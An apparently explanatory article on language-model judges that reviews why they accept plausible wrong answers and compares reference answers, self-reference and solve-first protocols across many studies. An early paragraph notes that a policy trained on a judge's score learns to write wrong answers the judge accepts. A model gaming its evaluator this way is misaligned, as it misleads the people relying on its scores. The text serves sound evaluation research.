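# Reference answers and solve-first protocols for language-model judges

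## What does a model judge do, and why does it accept confident wrong answers?

A model judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade answers written by a model or a person. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) first studied the practice systematically in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted a cheap substitute for human graders because older automatic metrics compare an answer's wording with a stored text and so fail on open questions. Their strongest judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

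Those humans were saying which chat reply they preferred. A judge can match such preferences well and still be bad at picking the correct reply. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 judges on both tasks in *Reliability without Validity*. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, ranked fifth at matching human preferences and twentieth at picking the correct answer.

A model judge works from a prompt. A typical template for judging single answers, from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), tells the model that it is an expert evaluator, gives it the question and one response, and asks for a written analysis followed by a score from 1 to 10. The response under review is called the candidate. In *From Generation to Judgment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) sort a judge's possible outputs into scores, rankings and selections. For questions of correctness, the output is often just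 a verdict of accept or reject. Judging with only the question and the candidate is called reference-free judging.

Benchmark builders use judges to mark answers that no simple program can mark. Engineers use them for best-of-N selection, which means generating N answers to a question and keeping the one the judge scores highest. In training, the judge's score can serve as the reward, so the model learns to write whatever scores well. A wrong answer that the judge accepts inflates the result in a benchmark and reaches a user in best-of-N selection. In training, the model is rewarded for that answer and learns to write more wrong answers that the judge will accept.

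### Single and pairwise grading

In single grading, the judge sees one candidate and gives it a score or a verdict. In pairwise grading, it sees two and says which is better or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues noted that the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of models, but that single scores can miss small differences between answers and may shift if the judge model changes. Comparing 20 models on one question takes 190 pairwise comparisons, while grading them singly takes 20 judgments. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise grading is central to collecting preferences for alignment training, while reward models, rubric-based marking and feedback to students need the absolute marks that single grading gives.

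Whether a judge scores replies or compares them directly can matter a great deal. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had a judge pick the best of four replies to each of 5,000 prompts. The judge's scores correlated moderately with the reference labels (0.47), but its picks captured only 21% of the gain that perfect picks would have achieved over random ones. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help a judge choose among replies to the same prompt, and the coarse scores tied in 67% of comparisons. In a test with two replies per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the captured share from 21% to 61%.

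When a judge compares two answers, its preference does not show whether the preferred one is correct, because both may be wrong.

### Error rates and kappa

A judge that gives verdicts can err in two directions. Suppose it grades 100 candidates, 80 of them correct and 20 wrong, with these results:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 80 correct candidates | 78 | 2 |
| 20 wrong candidates | 15 | 5 |

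The false-positive rate is the share of wrong candidates that the judge accepts, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false-negative rate is the share of correct candidates that it rejects, here 2 of 80, or 2.5%. Overall accuracy is 83%, since the judge gave the right verdict on 78 + 5 of the 100 candidates. Accuracy is high despite the false positives because most candidates are correct, so even a judge that accepted all of them would score 80%.

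Cohen's kappa corrects for this sort of luck. It compares the observed agreement p_o with p_e, the agreement that two graders would reach by chance given how often each of them says "correct":

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

In the example, p_o is 0.83. The judge accepts 93% of the candidates and 80% are correct, so chance agreement is 0.93 × 0.80 + 0.07 × 0.20 = 0.758. Kappa is then 0.072 / 0.242, or about 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The judge that accepts everything has a kappa of 0.

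Correcting for chance agreement lowers the scores of real judges too. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs labeled for objective correctness, Norman and colleagues measured 67% raw agreement but a kappa of only 0.31 for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer judges do much better. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, reached 81% and 0.61, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 96% and 0.84.

Kappa also depends on how common each label is, an objection raised in *Balanced Accuracy* (2025). If half of the 100 candidates were wrong and the judge kept the same two error rates, its accuracy would drop from 83% to 61% and its kappa from 0.30 to about 0.23. The error rates would not change, so they are safer to report.

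*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) reports a case in which a judge had high accuracy but accepted most wrong answers. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, answered 500 school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark and got 94% of them right. The same model then judged those answers. When it saw only the final answers, it agreed with the true labels 75.2% of the time and accepted 12 of the 30 wrong answers. When it also saw the reasoning, agreement rose to 94.6%, but it accepted 26 of the 30. Judged by agreement alone, this would look like an improvement. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions where only 23.2% of the answers were correct, adding the reasoning lowered agreement from 58.2% to 33.2%.

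### Looking right and being right

If a price of 100 rises by 20% and then falls by 20%, it ends at 96, because the rise takes it to 120 and 20% of 120 is 24. A candidate might instead answer 100, arguing that the two changes are equal and opposite and therefore cancel. The prose is clear and the conclusion fits the argument.

A judge can grade this answer by whether it looks right, checking that it is on topic, that each sentence follows from the last, and that the conclusion matches the reasoning. The candidate passes all three checks. Its mistake is the premise that the two changes are equal, and nothing in the wording shows that the premise is false. To check whether the answer is right, the judge needs something from outside the candidate, here the number 96 or the multiplication 120 × 0.8.

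A judge with no standard of its own has little to rely on except the candidate's justification, which supports only the candidate's answer. This is an interpretation of why justifications work so well, but several findings fit it. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 misgraded an elementary maths question that it could solve when asked separately. It was able to check the answers it was shown but followed them instead. This effect is known as anchoring, and later experiments measured it directly.

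Fluency by itself also affects whether judges accept an answer. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, into otherwise smooth reasoning. The argument for the answer stayed the same, yet nearly all the judges accepted fewer answers. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the statements came at the beginning. Length, long suspected of influencing judges, now seems to matter little, since Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges.

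Newer models still have this problem. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three judges, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, each graded 2,800 explanations of why a request had failed. When asked whether the stated reasons were true, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and those ratings barely separated explanations whose advice would have worked from the rest. Some of these high ratings are fair, since a reason can be true without being the only obstacle. But in response to the same prompt, Luna also rated whether changing the named facts would get the request allowed, and those ratings separated the two groups almost perfectly, so it could evidently tell them apart even though its correctness ratings did not reflect this.

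### An experiment that changed only the explanation

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) held the candidate answer fixed and varied only the explanation that came with it. The 14 judges were multimodal models, which take images as well as text, and ranged from an open model with 2 billion parameters to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a candidate, with no reference answer, and rated the candidate "definitely incorrect", "probably incorrect", "probably correct" or "definitely correct". The questions concerned medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models hallucinate. The main set had 96 wrong and 84 correct candidates, all from GPT-5.4 mini, which also wrote the explanations.

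A plain explanation was an ordinary justification of 80 to 100 words, written after the fact. A step-by-step explanation was the reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini had produced along with its answer. For the persuasive explanations it reworked that reasoning with one of 41 techniques, such as expert endorsement, compliments or threats. Two controls tested whether any text at all would do: a vacuous explanation that spoke of "key visual elements" without naming one, and a mismatched explanation that belonged to another question from the same field. Averaged over the 14 judges, the results were these:

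| Explanation | Wrong candidates rejected | Correct candidates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Vacuous | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% |

The judges' false-positive rate was already 57.6% before they saw any explanation, and a plausible explanation of any kind raised it to about 70%. Rejection of wrong candidates fell by 12.7 points with plain explanations, 13.8 with step-by-step ones and 12.5 with persuasive ones, so deliberate persuasion had no more effect than an ordinary justification. Across the 41 techniques, the amount of rhetoric in the explanations did not correlate with the size of the fall. Judges tend to err towards acceptance in text-only grading as well. In *SLMJury* (2026), accepted wrong answers made up 60% to 65% of the errors of the three best small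 judges.

A judge accepted 36% to 39% of even the wrong candidates it had called "definitely incorrect" once a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when the added text was vacuous. Support for the specific answer seems to cause these reversals.

Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the judges also rejected fewer correct candidates, which nearly offset the additional wrong candidates they accepted. To separate a judge's ability to tell correct candidates from wrong ones from its general willingness to accept, Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory, a standard tool for studying yes-or-no decisions. If W is the share of wrong candidates rejected, C is the share of correct candidates rejected, and z is the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then d′ = z(W) − z(C) measures how well a judge tells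 the two groups apart, and c = ½[z(W) + z(C)] measures how reluctant it is to accept any candidate. The three kinds of plausible explanation lowered c by 0.39 to 0.45 on average but did not clearly change d′, which means the judges became more willing to accept candidates in general while telling right from wrong about as well as before.

Knowing the right answer only partly protected judges from accepting wrong ones. On a further set of 70 easy questions with deliberately wrong candidates, the judges answered 93.2% correctly by themselves. They rejected 84% of the wrong candidates without an explanation and 77% with a persuasive one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly, but its rejection rate still fell by 6 points.

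Two judges instead rejected more wrong candidates when given a plausible explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate rose from 61.5% without an explanation to between 63.5% and 67.7% with one, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 28.1% to between 34.4% and 39.3%. The content of the explanation had little effect on Pro, since vacuous text shifted its criterion just as much. Luna got better at telling right from wrong with either kind of text, but on a second dataset, about objects in everyday scenes, plain explanations lowered its rejection of wrong candidates from 75.0% to 70.8%. The open models fared worst and lost about 20 points on average.

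The main set has only 96 wrong candidates, so each one changes a judge's rate by about a percentage point. The commercial judges also ran at the lowest available reasoning setting, and more reasoning might have helped them. But six open judges reasoned before the verdict, and explanations still raised their ratings of wrong candidates by 8 to 14 points out of 100. A one-line instruction to determine their own answer first, given with the candidate and a persuasive explanation already in view, recovered only about 3 of the 16 points that ten of the judges had lost.

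One remedy is to give the judge a reference answer, an answer or worked solution used as the standard of correctness, so that it can compare the candidate's 100 with 96. The other is a solve-first protocol, in which the judge produces its own solution before giving a verdict.

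## In what ways can a judge be given an answer to compare against?

When a judge works out its own answer to the price question, it matters whether it has already read the candidate's argument for 100 and how its own answer is used. The judge may weigh that answer along with everything else before giving a verdict, or the verdict may follow automatically from whether the two answers match.

The table lists six protocols, beginning with reference-free judging as the baseline.

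| Protocol | What the judge sees, in order | What it must write | What decides acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | Question and candidate together | A verdict, usually after some analysis | The judge's verdict |
| Recompute prompt | Question and candidate together, with an instruction to solve first | Its working, then a verdict | The judge's verdict |
| Self-reference | The question alone; then, in a new prompt, the question, its own earlier answer as the reference, and the candidate | An answer; then a comparison and a verdict | The judge's verdict |
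| Commit-first judging, candidate in view | Question and candidate together | Its own final answer, before any comparison | Whether that answer matches the candidate's |
| Blind solving | The question alone | Its own final answer | Whether that answer matches the candidate's |
| Verified reference | Question, an answer known to be correct, and the candidate | A comparison and a verdict | The judge's verdict |

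### The price example under each protocol

In reference-free judging, the prompt doesn't require the judge to multiply 120 by 0.8. If the judge only checks that the argument for 100 is internally consistent, it will accept that answer.

A recompute prompt instructs the judge to solve the problem before grading. A judge that does this properly writes 100 × 1.2 × 0.8 = 96 and rejects the candidate's answer. But the candidate's argument is already in the prompt, and a language model produces each word based on all the text before it. The judge may therefore write that a rise and a fall of 20% cancel, arrive at 100, and report that its own calculation confirms the candidate's answer. Even a judge that arrives at 96 could still accept the candidate's answer, because the prompt does not require the verdict to follow from the calculation.

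Self-reference takes two separate calls to the model. In the first, the judge sees only the question, worded as a user might ask it, and answers 96. In the second, it compares the candidate's answer of 100 with its own 96, which the prompt presents as the reference answer. The candidate's answer cannot influence the 96, because the judge has not seen it yet, but it can still influence the comparison, since the judge may find the candidate's reasoning more convincing than the reference's.

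Commit-first judging bases the verdict on the judge's own answer. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, left the candidate in view but made the judge write "My answer:" and a final answer before comparing the two. For the price question, the judge writes 96, which does not match the candidate's 100, so it rejects the candidate. The same judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to commit first and 71.9% under a similar recompute prompt, even though the recompute prompt told it to reject when uncertain.

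In blind solving, the judge answers 96 without reading the argument for 100, and a program can then compare the two numbers. Self-reference starts the same way but gives the 96 back to the judge for a further decision, whereas in blind solving the verdict depends only on whether the numbers match.

Let q be the question, c the candidate with its explanation, a the candidate's final answer and s the judge's own answer. In blind solving, s depends only on q, and the candidate passes only if s = a. Commit-first judging with the candidate in view uses the same rule, but s may also depend on c. In self-reference, s depends only on q, but the verdict depends on q, s and c together. All these protocols rely on s being right. A judge that treats the two changes as cancelling will answer 100 even when it solves blind, then accept the wrong candidate and reject a correct one.

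With a verified reference, the 96 comes from an answer key or another source that does not depend on the judge's ability to solve the problem. The judge still has to find the final answer in the candidate's prose and decide whether it is equivalent. For example, "96.00" and "4% below the starting price" are both correct. A reference can also be a worked solution, such as 120 × 0.8 = 96, which shows both that the candidate's answer is wrong and where its premise fails. The judge can still overrule the reference, because it gives the verdict.

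The protocols also differ in how much computation they need. Suppose a judge has to grade 16 candidates for one question in best-of-N selection. With a recompute prompt or commit-first judging in view of the candidate, it solves the problem 16 times. With self-reference it solves the problem once and makes 16 comparisons, and with blind solving it solves the problem once and a program does the matching. Solving once saves computation, but a mistake in that solution affects all 16 verdicts. A solution also takes more text than a verdict. In one of Zhou's experiments, a judge that scored candidates directly had a limit of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the blind solver had 2,048.

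Matching requires a final answer that can be checked for equality, such as a number or a multiple-choice option. An essay has no such answer, so a judge comparing essays with a reference has to rely on its own judgment.

### The experiment of 2023

Zheng and colleagues tested three of these protocols on ten mathematics questions. For each question, GPT-4 compared an answer from LLaMA-13B with one from Vicuna-13B, two small open models of the time. The researchers gave it each pair in both orders, which produced 20 judgments per prompt. A judgment counted as a failure if GPT-4 marked an incorrect answer as correct.

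| Prompt | Protocol | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Default | No reference | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| "Chain-of-thought" | Recompute prompt | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| "Reference-guided" | Self-reference | 3 of 20 (15%) |

The name of the last prompt is misleading, because the "reference" was GPT-4's own answer, which it generated in a separate call without access to the candidates. The fall from 70% to 15% is therefore evidence for self-reference and does not show what an answer key would achieve. Zheng and colleagues use "reference-guided grading" for any prompt that includes a reference solution, whatever its origin. A later audit found errors in the reference answers of MT-Bench, their benchmark, so one cannot assume that such references are correct.

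The prompts also differed in their criteria, not just the protocol. The default prompt listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail for GPT-4 to consider, while the other two listed only correctness and helpfulness. The narrower criteria may explain some of the fall from 14 failures to 6. The recompute and self-reference prompts had the same criteria, so they make a cleaner comparison, but they differ by only three failures. If the judgments were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 45% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. They are not fully independent, since each question counts twice. The experiment provides good evidence that the default prompt was poor, but only weak evidence that self-reference beats a recompute prompt.

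The individual transcripts are more informative about how the judge went wrong. The elementary question mentioned earlier, which GPT-4 could solve by itself, was to find the total price of five novels at $20, three history books at $30 and two philosophy books at $45. The correct total is $280, but the candidates answered $115 and $295. Under the default prompt, GPT-4 correctly calculated the subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, then wrote that they add up to $295 and declared the second candidate correct. Its only arithmetic error was in the final sum, where it could have copied the candidate's figure.

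The recompute prompt did not prevent this. Another problem was to count the integers that satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The solutions lie strictly between −15 and 5, so there are 19 integers, from −14 to 4. One candidate answer gave only the number 19. The other set out a derivation in two cases, found the correct range and miscounted it as 20. GPT-4 was told to solve the problem independently first, but it reproduced the second candidate's derivation almost word for word, including the miscount, and rejected the correct answer. When it solved the problem on its own, it counted ten integers in one case and nine in the other and got 19.

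Zheng and colleagues saw the judge repeat a candidate's mistake this way in many cases, so they had the judge write its own solution in a separate call.

### The LLMBar and Arena-Hard prompts

Later benchmarks took up both ideas. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used self-reference on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of outputs in which one output follows the instruction and the other does not but often looks better. In one pair, the instruction is to say what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The good output says only that there was an independence referendum, while the bad one describes the region and its independence movement at length without mentioning the vote.

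In the first call, the judge model writes its own response to the instruction, following a system prompt to be concise. The comparison prompt then includes this response under a heading that attributes it to "a strong AI assistant", and the judge is not told that the response is its own.

With the same list of grading rules in both prompts, adding the reference raised GPT-4's accuracy in choosing the right output only slightly, from 83.7% to 85.2%. On the pairs designed to mislead judges, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 82.6%. Asking GPT-4 to explain its reasoning before choosing, with no reference, lowered accuracy on those pairs to 76.6%, because the explanations often favored the more polished output.

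The gain is small, possibly because the prompt supplies a reference but hardly explains how to use it. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) criticizes LLMBar's prompt and similar ones for this, and proposes asking the judge which candidate is closer to the reference in quality and content. That instruction is clearer, but it also changes the standard to resemblance to the reference, and two good answers to an open question may not resemble each other.

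Arena-Hard went back to a single prompt for both answering and judging. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built it from 500 difficult user requests to chatbots, as described in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. The judge compares a model's response with a fixed baseline model's, in both orders. The prompt first instructs the judge to generate its own answer: "You must provide your answers before judging any answers." The judge then compares both responses with its own, corrects any mistakes, and considers helpfulness, relevance, concision and, where needed, creativity. It chooses one of five verdicts, ranging from one response being significantly better, through a tie, to the other being significantly better.

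*JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for reproducing such benchmarks, summarizes this as the judge generating its own reference answer. The method differs from self-reference because both responses are already in the prompt when the judge writes its answer, so they can influence it. As in commit-first judging, the judge must write an answer before it compares the responses, but a match with that answer doesn't decide the verdict. The judge also weighs several other considerations and can ignore its answer altogether.

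The judge does this in a published example. A user asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, which represents music as text. The judge first composed its own melody in D major and 3/4 time. It then assessed the two candidates by their keys, repeats and sections, and preferred the one with the more traditional structure, without referring to its own melody again. This may be sensible grading, since there is no single correct folk tune, but writing an answer first contributed little to it. On a mathematics question, the same instruction amounts to a recompute prompt and has the weakness shown in the inequality example.

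### What evaluation frameworks supply by default

Most developers base their judge prompts on a template from an evaluation framework, a software package for testing AI systems. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) examined the 27 judge configurations in the default templates and documented examples of eight widely used frameworks: DeepEval, Ragas, Promptfoo, OpenAI Evals, Braintrust autoevals, LangChain, Arize Phoenix and MLflow. Gozel set aside three for subjective tasks, where committing to an answer in advance has no clear meaning, and checked the other 24.

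A configuration counted as commit-first if the judge had to state its own answer in machine-readable form before any comparison with the candidate, and if acceptance was decided by whether the candidate matched that answer. In Gozel's general description of the method, the judge works from the question alone, which is blind solving, but a judge that could see the candidate when committing to an answer would also meet these conditions.

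None of the 24 configurations met them. Each made a single call with the question, the candidate and any reference together, and used the judge's overall verdict. Nine used a recompute prompt, but all nine descend from one template, so they do not represent nine independent decisions to use that protocol. Gozel traced the template's spread between frameworks through a distinctive typing error that people had copied with it. Thirteen configurations supplied a reference answer. Some of these may also have used a recompute prompt, so the counts do not show how many configurations had neither.

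Thirteen of the 24 still give the judge a reference, and if that reference is correct, the judge doesn't need to produce its own answer. Gozel objects that the judge still gives the only verdict in these thirteen, so no separate check can disagree with it. That is a real weakness, but a different one from having nothing to compare the candidate with. One reason none of the frameworks matches answers by default may be that a general template has to handle summaries and chat replies as well as numbers, and summaries and chat replies have no single final answer to match.

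The census covers what the frameworks supplied, but developers often modify a template before using it. It also dates quickly, although Gozel rechecked the current releases on the day of submission and found that only DeepEval had a new version, with no relevant changes. Gozel declares a competing interest as the founder of Evaluator Integrity, a company that works on assessing automated evaluators. A finding that popular frameworks lack an effective safeguard would help such a company. But anyone can check the judgments, because the software is public and Gozel published the version, file path and digital fingerprint behind each one.

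## How much does a correct reference answer help?

How much a verified reference helps depends mostly on whether the judge can answer the question by itself. The reference improves grading somewhat if the judge can and a great deal if it can't.

An early test with factual questions showed that judges with references can agree closely with people. In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) had three models answer 100 questions from each of three datasets, then grade all the answers as true or false using a reference. On TriviaQA, whose answers are short, Llama 3.1 70B's verdicts on GPT-3.5's answers agreed with the majority verdict of three human graders at a kappa of 0.93. TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, was harder: the judges' majority vote passed 48% of Llama's answers, while the humans passed 55%. Every judge in the main experiment had a reference,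 so these results do not show how much the reference contributed.

### The same judges with and without a reference

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) ran the missing comparison in *No Free Labels*. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked solutions, spending about an hour on each. One is about how a company should account for phones that it leases for two years from April 1, 2023, paying $3,000 upfront and $9,000 at the end of each year. The reference answer spreads the $21,000 total evenly over the two years, for an expense of $7,875 in the nine months through December. A judge that doesn't know the accounting rule might well accept an answer that records only the $3,000 already paid.

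The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each of the 1,200 responses. The researchers dropped the 14% on which the graders reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges. In single grading they labeled a response correct or incorrect, and in pairwise grading they picked the correct response from a pair that contained one of each. Each verdict was the majority of five runs, and if a judge changed its choice when the two responses swapped places, the result counted as a tie.

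The judges had also answered the questions as candidates, so Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions each judge got right from those it got wrong. The table gives the kappa between judges and human graders in pairwise grading with no reference, with the judge's own answer as the reference (self-reference), and with a human-written reference.

| Judge | Judge's own answer to the question | No reference | Self-reference | Human reference |
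|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Right | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

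A human reference raised GPT-4o's kappa by 0.53 on questions it had answered incorrectly and by 0.14 on questions it had answered correctly. Self-reference gave over half of the 0.14 gain, but it did not help any of the five judges on questions they had answered incorrectly, where the reference was their own wrong answer.

It is less obvious why a human reference helps on questions the judge can answer. One possible reason is that the reference-free prompt only asked the judge to identify mistakes, so it may never have worked out the answer itself. Another is that a model that gets a question right once may get it wrong on another attempt.

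A good reference can matter more than a stronger judge. In single grading over all questions, Qwen 2.5 7B with human references reached a kappa of 0.63, while the much stronger GPT-4o without references reached 0.47. A second set of prompts, written from scratch, gave the same two figures. References also narrowed the range across the five judges, from 0.24–0.47 to 0.63–0.78. But the judge must still be able to use the reference. METEOR, an older metric that compares wording, reached only 0.28 at picking the correct response from a pair, even with the human references.

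Some of the gain in agreement probably comes from a standard the judge shared with the human graders, and would not appear if the graders had worked independently. The graders saw the same references and were told to treat them as correct and to fail any response whose intermediate steps disagreed with them. A judge given the reference therefore had the graders' standard, while a judge without it had to infer how strict to be. The single-grading results for questions that GPT-4o got wrong also have wide margins, with a kappa of 0.81 ± 0.13 with a human reference and 0.16 ± 0.14 without, though the two ranges are far apart.

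### What makes a reference work

A human-written reference might help because it is correct, because experts write clear solutions, or just because it gives the judge something to compare with. To separate these explanations, Krumdick and colleagues tested three other kinds of reference: GPT-4o answers that people had verified as correct, human references edited to reach a wrong conclusion, and references taken at random from other questions. They ran the comparison on the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly and pooled the results from all five judges.

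| Reference | Kappa with human graders |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 ± 0.06 |
| Written by GPT-4o, checked as correct | 0.61 ± 0.07 |
| Random | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
| None | 0.46 ± 0.08 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 ± 0.06 |

Random references made no clear difference, so putting just any text in the reference's place isn't enough. The checked GPT-4o answers came close to the human ones, and the margins overlap. They also partly address the worry about shared standards, because they raised kappa from 0.46 to 0.61 even though the human graders had not used them. They helped most on questions that the judge itself had answered incorrectly, where they raised kappa from 0.22 to 0.52, compared with 0.57 for human references.

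The judges performed worse with the wrong references than with none. The prompt stated that the reference was always correct, so they rejected many correct responses that disagreed with it, although GPT-4o sometimes identified the error and did not follow the reference.

Krumdick and colleagues conclude that people needn't write references from scratch but should at least check the ones a model writes. When they audited the GPT-4 references that came with MT-Bench, they found that 15 of the 40 for mathematics and reasoning questions (37.5%) either had a wrong answer or reached the right one by invalid reasoning. One question asks for the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3), which is 3. The reference uses the correct formula but calculates (−1) × 3 as 3 instead of −3. The terms then cancel to zero, which leads to the false conclusion that the three points lie on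 a line and form no triangle. A judge that trusted this reference would reject every correct answer to the question. For their own experiment, the researchers rewrote and verified all 40 references.

Correct references also reduced self-preference, the tendency of a model to overrate its own answers. With every kind of reference, the judges had a higher average false-positive rate on their own responses than on those of other models. The gap was particularly large when they had no reference or used their own answer as the reference. The latter makes sense, because a judge that makes the same mistake in its response and its reference will see that the two agree. A human reference lowered both rates and narrowed the gap.

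A different model can sometimes supply a useful reference even if nobody checks it. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) studies judges that decide whether an AI agent filled in each value correctly when calling a software tool, such as a date or an account number. In the proposed method, a separate model works out the expected value from the full history of the task before it sees the agent's choice. All six judges got better at ranking correct values above wrong ones when they were given this expected value. The judges included specialized scoring models and open language models of up to 27 billion parameters, but no general-purpose frontier model.

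### A frontier judge in 2026

The judges in *No Free Labels* date from 2024, and a newer model can answer many more questions unaided. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on questions where that advantage is small. Its 755 questions concern perovskite solar cells, a newer alternative to silicon cells. A typical question asks for the median efficiency of a group of devices or the number of papers that meet some condition. A program calculated the correct answers from 45,441 device records.

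Six question-answering systems built on the open model Qwen3-14B produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. Each judge graded them from the question and the answer alone, with the addition of the reference answer and a rule for how close a number had to be, or with the addition of up to eight passages that the system had retrieved from the literature and any database queries it had run.

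| Judge | Information given | Kappa | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reference | 0.98 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| | Retrieved material | 0.58 | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| | Neither | 0.56 | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reference | 0.67 | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| | Retrieved material | 0.23 | 30.1% | 40.9% |
| | Neither | 0.09 | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reference | 0.62 | 17.0% | 7.3% |
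| | Retrieved material | 0.25 | 25.6% | 44.5% |
| | Neither | 0.11 | 58.0% | 22.4% |

Both small judges did better with a reference than Opus 5.5 did without one, the same pattern as with Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-4o.

The retrieved material barely helped Opus, because eight passages are not enough to determine a median taken over hundreds of papers. But Opus also did poorly on questions about a single paper, accepting 35% of wrong answers with no help and 30% with the passages. A paper usually reports several cells, so a wrong answer may quote a real efficiency that belongs to a different cell.

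These errors changed which system appeared to be best. With the reference, Opus ranked all six systems in the correct order. Without it, both Qwen judges gave first place to a system that answered from memory without access to the literature and was right only 4.2% of the time. Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3% of that system's wrong answers. Opus without the reference did not rank that system first, but it accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from a system that queried the database, so it estimated that system's accuracy at 66.4% when it was 52.6%.

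A judge can also estimate overall accuracy well while grading individual answers poorly. With the retrieved material, Opus's grades gave an overall accuracy of 20.8%, almost exactly the true figure, because the wrong answers it accepted roughly offset the correct ones it rejected.

The questions are an extreme case, since no judge could calculate such statistics from memory. The answer key also defined which verdicts counted as correct, so the kappa of 0.98 measures how accurately Opus applied the key and would not reveal errors in it. Han and colleagues have not released the questions or the verdicts, so others cannot check the result.

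Source material is more useful when it states the answer outright. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested a judge on HaluEval, a dataset that pairs correct answers to factual questions with invented ones. The judge's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of wrong answers rejected and the share of correct answers accepted, was 0.645 with neither source nor reference, 0.852 with the source and 0.919 with the reference, where chance is 0.5. Part of the reference's lead is automatic, because a correct candidate here repeats the reference and is easy to recognize. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers accepted, is a fairer comparison, and it was 15.0% with the source and 11.8% with the reference. On news summaries, where many different texts are acceptable, adding a reference to the source made the judge worse.

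### Too generous or too strict

Without a reference, judges usually err by giving wrong answers too much credit. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found this tendency when they tested judges in three languages and varied whether the prompt contained a reference and where it appeared. In some settings, adding a reference changed as many as 85% of the verdicts, and comparison with a sample of human grades showed that the changes were generally for the better. The 85% is the largest effect they found, so a typical gain will be smaller. They recommend grading a sample with references first to find out how far a judge can be trusted without them.

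Numerical ratings have a similar problem. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges rated responses to 5,000 prompts, and their scores clustered near the top of the scale. According to the paper, this happens because most responses seem strong when a judge sees them in isolation.

Some judges are too strict. Without a reference, Opus 5.5 rejected 30.7% of the correct answers about solar cells and accepted 11.1% of the wrong ones. Because wrong answers were almost four times as common as correct ones, it still overestimated the systems' overall accuracy, putting it at 23.0%. In one of the HaluEval tests by Kumar and colleagues, a judge that saw the question and the answer flagged 54% of correct answers as wrong. It flagged only 20% when it saw the answer without the question. They suggest that the question led the judge to recall its own answer and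 treat it as the reference, though the two prompts also differed in wording.

Telling the judge to be stricter therefore can't easily make up for a missing reference. It might help Qwen3-8B, which accepted 58% of wrong answers, but it would make Opus reject even more correct answers. A reference lowered both error rates for all three judges that Han and colleagues tested.

### Judges that reason at length

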